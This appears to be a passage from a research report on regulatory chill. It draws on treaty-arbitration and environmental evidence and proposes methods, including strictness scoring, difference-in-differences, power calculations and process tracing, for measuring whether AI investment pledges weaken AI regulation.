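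Governments can also avoid treaty claims by paying companies. Germany agreed to pay the coal companies RWE and LEAG €4.35 billion for closing their lignite mines and power stations, and in return they gave up the right to bring treaty claims over the closures. The threat of arbitration may have raised the compensation without weakening the coal phase-out. Tienhaara and three colleagues estimated in *Science* in 2022 that cancelling oil and gas projects to meet climate goals could expose governments to claims of up to $340 billion. That figure is an upper limit on claims, and companies would probably win far less.

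Tienhaara et al. add that the cost of defending a claim is hardest on indebted countries in the Global South. Berge and Berger seem to contradict this, since they found regulatory chill in capable states, but both could be right. Berge and Berger's data cover only what happens after a claim is filed, and an indebted government may give in to a threat before then.

Legal protection for climate rules has improved. Britain left the Energy Charter Treaty in April 2025 and the EU followed in June, although the treaty protects existing investments for another 20 years. *Thawing the "Regulatory Chill" Effects of ISDS Claims* proposes that states defend climate measures with existing doctrines of customary international law. The International Court of Justice strengthened that argument in July 2025, when it advised that states have legal duties to protect the climate, including in how they handle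 fossil fuels. A government can now tell arbitrators that it restricted coal because the law required it to act. *Mapping Climate-Related Investment Arbitrations*, by Fermeglia, Higham and colleagues, sorts climate-related claims into types, which should help researchers separate challenges to climate policy from disputes like those over Spain's subsidies.

New Zealand loosened a climate rule without losing any treaty case. It banned new permits for offshore oil and gas exploration in 2018, and its parliament lifted the ban in 2025. The government said the ban had scared off investors as gas supplies ran low, and it set aside NZ$200 million to invest alongside companies in new gas fields. Fear of arbitration may have limited the original ban, but New Zealand lifted it to attract investment.

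### Competition for investment without a treaty claim

The economist Eric Neumayer called this second kind of pressure "regulatory chill". In his definition, which Côté quotes, rich countries may lower environmental standards, or fail to raise them, for fear that mobile capital will go elsewhere. A country can therefore suffer from regulatory chill without changing its standards, while a race to the bottom requires one or more countries to lower theirs. Tienhaara and others later extended the term to arbitration.

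Companies mostly don't move to escape strict rules, but officials may still act as if they would. Berge and Berger cite work by Neumayer and by Dong, Gong and Zhao as evidence that competition for foreign investment can loosen environmental rules. In Dong, Gong and Zhao's 2012 theoretical model of a richer and a poorer country, however, the arrival of foreign companies can lead the host to raise its emission standard, depending partly on the size of the two markets.

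In a 2006 model by Matthew Cole, Robert Elliott and Per Fredriksson, the effect of foreign investment on environmental policy depends on how corruptible the government is. Local and foreign companies jointly lobby for a lower pollution tax, so more foreign companies mean more lobbying, which pushes the tax down if officials are easily swayed. But foreign companies also increase competition and output, so a government that cares about public welfare has less need to hold the tax down to support production and can raise it. Using data from 33 countries, Cole, Elliott and Fredriksson found that foreign investment was associated with laxer environmental policy where governments were highly corruptible and with stricter policy where they were not.

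The test measures investment that has already arrived, not what a government gives up to win a particular project. Countries with honest officials also differ from others in many other ways that produce strict rules. Still, the result explains why studies that average over all countries may find no race to the bottom or to the top.

US states compete for investment under more similar conditions than countries do, because they share a legal system and currency. David Konisky (2007) studied how strictly states enforced federal laws on air, water and hazardous waste. He found that states responded to enforcement in the states they competed with for investment, whether those competitors were stricter or more lenient. In a race to the bottom, they would respond only to more lenient competitors. Federal minimum standards may have helped prevent such a race by limiting how far a state could loosen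 the rules.

Trade can also push standards up. Canadian regulators told Côté that they wanted to match American rules, and Canada tightened its vehicle emission limits largely for that reason. Carmakers that sell on both sides of the border prefer one standard, and it is usually the larger market's. This works for rules on products but helps a government much less with rules on a mine or a power station, because foreign customers rarely ask how the electricity was made.

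The two strands of research suggest that different governments are at risk. Berge and Berger found that treaty claims slow down capable bureaucracies, which know enough to worry about them. Cole, Elliott and Fredriksson found that foreign investment loosens rules where officials are corruptible, a problem that tends to accompany weak institutions. In a country with a careful legal department and honest ministers, the likelier problem is therefore delay after an investor files a claim. Where companies can easily sway ministers, the government may drop the rule without any investor having to file a claim.

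## How far the treaty evidence applies to AI, and how to measure the effect

The tobacco and environmental studies mostly measured how governments responded when a company claimed compensation, or threatened to. An AI investment pledge pressures officials differently. The last column of the table gives the likely effect of each difference on AI rules, compared with the effect of treaty claims on tobacco and environmental rules.

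| | Arbitration threat | AI investment pledge | Effect on AI rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment at stake | Already made | Still to come | Larger, because the investor can still build elsewhere |
| Legal price of refusing | Damages and legal costs | None | Smaller, because the government owes nothing |
| Who makes the threat | A foreign investor with a suitable treaty | Any firm or fund, or a foreign government | Larger, because more parties can do it and some control tariffs |
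| Visibility | Claims often public, threats mostly private | Pledges public, conditions often tacit | Larger, because a minister can announce the money without mentioning the concession |
| Firms behind it | Usually one | Sometimes dozens | Smaller, because the firms want different things |
| Speed of rule changes | Years or decades | Months | Larger, because a short delay matters more |

Legal costs weighed heavily on small countries in the tobacco disputes, but a government that turns down an investment pledge has no such costs. In a treaty dispute, a tribunal eventually decides whether the claim was sound, and New Zealand passed its plain packaging law soon after the first tobacco rulings. No tribunal decides whether a company's threat to build elsewhere was empty, so a government worried about losing AI investment can't wait for a ruling.

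The most important difference between tobacco and AI may be how fast AI changes. New Zealand took roughly two and a half years longer than Australia to get from deciding on plain packaging to putting it into effect, and cigarettes did not become more dangerous in that time. The EU's AI Act has been in force for less time than that. A rule on frontier AI delayed for that long might have to deal with models far more capable than its drafters had in mind.

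Berge and Berger distinguish three kinds of regulatory chill. Officials may anticipate claims while drafting a rule (anticipatory chill), react to a particular threat or claim (specific response chill), or react to a finished case (precedential chill). Their data cover only filed and finished cases, and an AI pledge involves neither, so their finding of no overall chill is weak evidence about pledges. Studies of competition for investment, such as Konisky's on how strictly US states enforce pollution rules, are more relevant.

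AI investment pledges are easier to study than arbitration threats in one respect, because companies announce them with a date and an amount, while letters threatening arbitration usually stay private.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Searches of the preprint server arXiv and the web found no study that measures how investment conditions affect AI rules. The searches covered work from 2025 and 2026 on AI investment and the strictness of rules, regulatory chill, races to the bottom, and the threat to withhold broadband money. They could have missed an unpublished or paywalled study.

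The closest studies concern the effect of rules on business, which helps to estimate q but not the effect of business on rules. *In search for a 'Brussels Innovation Effect'*, by Tomić and Dragičević, examines whether EU laws, including the AI Act, reduced patent applications. Bothner (2026), in a European Central Bank working paper, finds that EU countries with better institutions and less burdensome regulation invest a larger share in high-tech industries.

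*Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) tests whether candidates used less AI-generated material after their state regulated it. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses six US Senate hearings for industry influence on early ideas about AI law, but does not cover investment conditions.

### Scoring how strict a law is

To measure whether regulation has weakened, a researcher first needs a measure of its strictness. The number of laws is a poor measure. Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026) counts each law once, but notes that one broad law can have more impact than many narrow ones.

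It is better to list a law's duties and rate each one. The illustrative table below rates one of them, the duty to assess a frontier model's large-scale risks, as of December 2026. The threshold refers to the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train the model.

| Feature | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | EU | California | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Binds nobody | Exempts some developers, for example by revenue | Binds every developer serving the market | 2 | 1 | 2 |
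| Threshold | Covers no current model | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Start date | None | Fixed for later | In force | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Penalty | None | Fixed maximum fine | Share of turnover | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Enforcement | No fines for now | Authorities can seek fines | Authorities can also inspect the model and order changes | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | | **10** | **6** | **6** |

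California and South Korea tie, although California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation and South Korea only about $20,000. Which one looks stricter depends on the weights: California leads 7 to 6 if enforcement counts twice, while South Korea leads 8 to 7 if scope does.

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) recommends that researchers declare any special weights before scoring and also report the result with equal weights. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), which scores misinformation laws, gives a power to impose fines three times the weight of a power to order corrections, and imprisonment five times. Equal weights produced the same regional pattern. This suggests that the choice of weights matters little when comparing large groups of countries, but it could still affect a close comparison between two.

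The EU's high-risk duties had a fixed future start date both before and after the Digital Omnibus delayed them by 16 months, so they get 1 point either way. The researcher should therefore record the start date itself and the day legislators voted to change it.

Missing information can also distort the result. Prabhakar and colleagues give the lowest score only when a defined search shows that a provision doesn't exist. If the search is inconclusive, they leave the item out and report how much of the law they could score. They also rate legal force separately from detail, because a voluntary guideline can be more detailed than a statute. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) similarly separates binding duties already in force from laws that a country has adopted but not yet applied.

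### Datasets of AI laws

The most convenient source of texts is AGORA, a downloadable archive of AI laws, bills and standards. Its publisher, the Emerging Technology Observatory, warns in its *Documentation* that the archive excludes general laws, such as civil rights and securities law, even where they apply to AI. It is also missing some documents and leans towards the United States.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* uses a language model to classify about 1,000 AGORA documents, most of them US proposals. The model tends to overstate what documents cover. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) uses these results to score how well documents cover each economic sector. A document gets the top score for describing governance measures clearly and in detail, so a voluntary standard can score as high as a statute.

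Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) produced the dataset closest to what a study of weakening regulation needs, in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. They read laws and guidance provision by provision and recorded who bears each duty, whether it is binding, and which provisions they had confirmed were absent. Only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample had a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models.

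Their sample excludes the United States and China, where companies build most frontier models, as well as all defence and national security rules. It also covers only one date, 30 July 2026, so it cannot be used to measure change over time.

riadeane (2026), in *AI Regulation Map*, offers monthly scores for 196 countries. An AI model does the research and scoring, and nobody audits it. A score of 5 means the current global frontier, so a country's score can fall because another country tightened its rules. A researcher who used these scores could mistake that for weakening.

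Comparable measures of responsible AI governance first appeared in 2024, according to *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026). One of them, the *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), gives binding frameworks more points than voluntary ones. It also rewards civil society engagement and other supporting conditions, so a country could rise in the index without tightening its safety rules. No dataset includes rules that officials abandoned before anyone drafted them.

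### Difference-in-differences

With scores from before and after a set of pledges, a researcher can calculate a difference-in-differences estimate:

effect = (change in strictness where investment was at stake) − (change where it was not)

Jia, Jin and Wagman used the same method to study the GDPR's effect on venture capital. In this invented example, ten jurisdictions received a conditional pledge and ten did not.

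| | Average score before | Average score after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a pledge | 4 | 5 | +1 |
| Without a pledge | 3 | 6 | +3 |
| Estimated effect | | | **−2** |

The estimate suggests that the pledges left the rules 2 points weaker than they would otherwise have been. A researcher who looked only at the first group would miss this effect, because rules became stricter in both groups.

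This is correct only if the first group would also have gained 3 points without the pledges, an assumption economists call parallel trends. But investors choose where to put their money. Suppose they chose the first ten jurisdictions because the governments there already disliked strict rules, and those jurisdictions would have gained only 1 point even without the pledges. The true effect of the pledges is then zero, but the estimate is still −2. This is a realistic worry because Bothner's results suggest that high-tech investment is already higher where regulation is less burdensome.

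No test can settle whether the assumption holds, because it concerns what would have happened without the pledges (Stone, Schuler and colleagues, *Choosing an analytic approach*, 2025). Researchers usually check whether the two groups moved together in earlier years. These checks often miss real differences, according to *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), and AI law has few earlier years to check.

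Stone and colleagues list two other assumptions that investment conditions could easily violate. One is that nobody reacts in advance. A government that softens a bill while it negotiates with an investor has already lowered its score by the time the company announces the pledge, so the estimate misses the concession.

The other assumption is that one jurisdiction's treatment doesn't affect the others. Suppose an investor offers North a campus on condition that it drops its testing rule, and South drops its own rule to compete. Both scores fall by the same amount, so the estimated effect is zero even though the offer has removed both rules. The method is therefore least reliable in a race to the bottom, where the effect of investment conditions would be largest.

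### A test with US states

The threat to withhold broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws reached every state on the same day, but some had far more to lose. A researcher could rank states by their leftover broadband money as a share of their annual budgets. If the threat worked, AI laws should have tightened less in the top-ranked states than elsewhere between the 2025 and 2026 sessions.

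Broadband Breakfast reported that legislators have introduced AI bills in all 50 states. Montana, Nevada, North Dakota and Texas hold no regular session in even-numbered years, which leaves 46 states to compare in those years.

Investors did not choose which states would be exposed, so this test avoids the worst problem with pledges. The amount left over depends mainly on how much federal money a state received and how cheaply it could connect its remaining homes. But the most exposed states are often rural and Republican, and might have regulated AI lightly anyway.

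The researcher could therefore also compare AI bills with bills on a subject the order didn't threaten, such as data privacy, in the same state. If a state became equally reluctant to pass both, the broadband money is probably not the reason. Moehlecke similarly compared challenged and unchallenged tobacco rules. The test should also account for AI committees, because states that have them have been more likely to pass consumer protection laws. According to *Regulating AI* (2026), 31 states have set up such committees.

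It is less clear how much money legislators thought they could lose. In June 2025, Assemblywoman Tasha Boerner withdrew a California bill that would have required internet providers to offer $15 broadband plans. Boerner said that new federal programme rules put the state's entire $1.86 billion at risk, according to Broadband Breakfast. A legislator who thinks this way about AI would fear losing much more than the leftover money. The researcher should therefore also rank the states by their full allocations and see whether the result changes.

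### A test with EU provisions

The second test compares provisions within one law, the AI Act. A researcher would list the provisions as they stood in February 2025, mark those that investors objected to before the Commission proposed its amendments that November, and check whether legislators weakened the marked provisions more often than the others. All the provisions were subject to the same legislators, tariff threats and worries about competitiveness, so these factors can't easily explain a difference.

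A rough comparison of the main groups of duties shows no link between what companies asked for and what legislators eased, since legislators eased half the groups whether or not companies had asked for a pause. Of the two groups that companies asked to pause in their letter of July 2025, legislators delayed the high-risk duties and left those for general-purpose models unchanged. Of four groups that the letter did not ask to pause, they loosened two (marking AI-generated content and staff training) but not the other two (existing bans and other transparency duties). Six groups are far too few for a proper test, but the Act has 113 articles, so a proper test could compare individual provisions.

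Companies object most to duties that are expensive or not ready, and legislators might loosen those duties even if no one objected. A fair comparison would match each contested provision with an uncontested one that was equally far behind schedule.

The test also has to separate investors from other companies. The Paris investors never named a provision of the Act, so unless their private submissions become public, the test would mostly measure ordinary lobbying by companies that have to comply.

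### Why small effects would go unnoticed

Even a well-designed test needs enough jurisdictions. The table gives the smallest effect that a simple comparison would detect four times out of five, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm. It assumes that changes in strictness have a standard deviation of 3 points across jurisdictions, so about two-thirds fall within 3 points of the average.

| Jurisdictions with investment at stake | Jurisdictions without | Smallest detectable effect |
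|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 4.7 points |
| 4 | 196 | 4.2 points |
| 10 | 10 | 3.8 points |
| 23 | 23 | 2.5 points |
| 35 | 35 | 2.0 points |

With ten jurisdictions in each group, as in the invented example, the comparison would miss a true effect of 2 points about two-thirds of the time. Adding comparison jurisdictions helps little when only four received a pledge, because random variation among those four remains. *Extensions for Inference in Difference-in-Differences with Few Treated Clusters* (2023) shows formally that with a fixed number of treated units, the estimate doesn't converge to the true value as the comparison group grows.

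Only a few jurisdictions have binding duties for frontier models, so most of the world has no such rules to weaken. *Navigating Global AI Regulation* (2026) collected 242 AI laws and policy documents from 68 jurisdictions, 45 of which had only one document.

Even a long record may not reveal a policy's effect. Griffin, Schuler and colleagues (2021), in *Moving beyond the classic difference-in-differences model*, simulated the effect of state policies on opioid deaths, using 50 states and 18 years of data. Many common statistical models detected a real effect less than 10 percent of the time. Comparable data on AI laws cover about three years.

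A study that finds no effect may therefore be too small to detect one. *‘Not finding causal effect’ is not ‘finding no causal effect’* re-examines a study that found no effect of school closures on COVID-19. Even with the data altered so that closures cut infections by 50 or 80 percent, the original method might not have found a statistically significant effect.

### Process tracing

With so few cases, a researcher may learn more by studying each one closely. In process tracing, the researcher works out what each explanation predicts and then checks those predictions against documents and interviews. If the Paris pledge caused the delay to the EU's high-risk duties, internal papers from 2025 should describe a delay as a way to help secure the €150 billion. If late technical standards caused it, early drafts should tie the new dates to the standards bodies' timetable. If French and German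 pressure caused it, the dates should have moved after those governments made their requests.

Evidence is useful only if it is more likely under one explanation than under the others. A commissioner would praise the pledge whether or not it influenced the law, so a speech praising it is not evidence of influence. An internal memo linking the pledge to a particular amendment would be much more informative.

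Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the pledge mattered. Suppose also that a search would find a memo saying so 60 percent of the time if the pledge did matter, and 10 percent of the time if it didn't, perhaps because an official exaggerated. Finding the memo raises the researcher's estimate to 60 percent (0.12 ÷ 0.20). Searching and not finding it lowers the estimate only to 10 percent (0.08 ÷ 0.80). The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why failing to find a memo is weaker evidence than finding one.

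Berge and Berger describe a case in which mining companies threatened Indonesia with arbitration over a ban on open-pit mining in protected forests, and the government then apparently let them mine on the island of Halmahera. Ordinary lobbying could also explain that sequence. But the environment minister had said that Indonesia might face compensation claims it could not pay, which we wouldn't expect if lobbying were the only cause. Ministers can use a legal threat as an excuse, so a researcher would still want to see the government's internal legal advice.

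The most useful people to interview about AI rules are the civil servants who prepare the first drafts. If they settle worries about investment before a proposal reaches the minister, as Canadian officials usually do with treaty concerns, the minister can honestly deny that fear of losing an investment influenced the bill.
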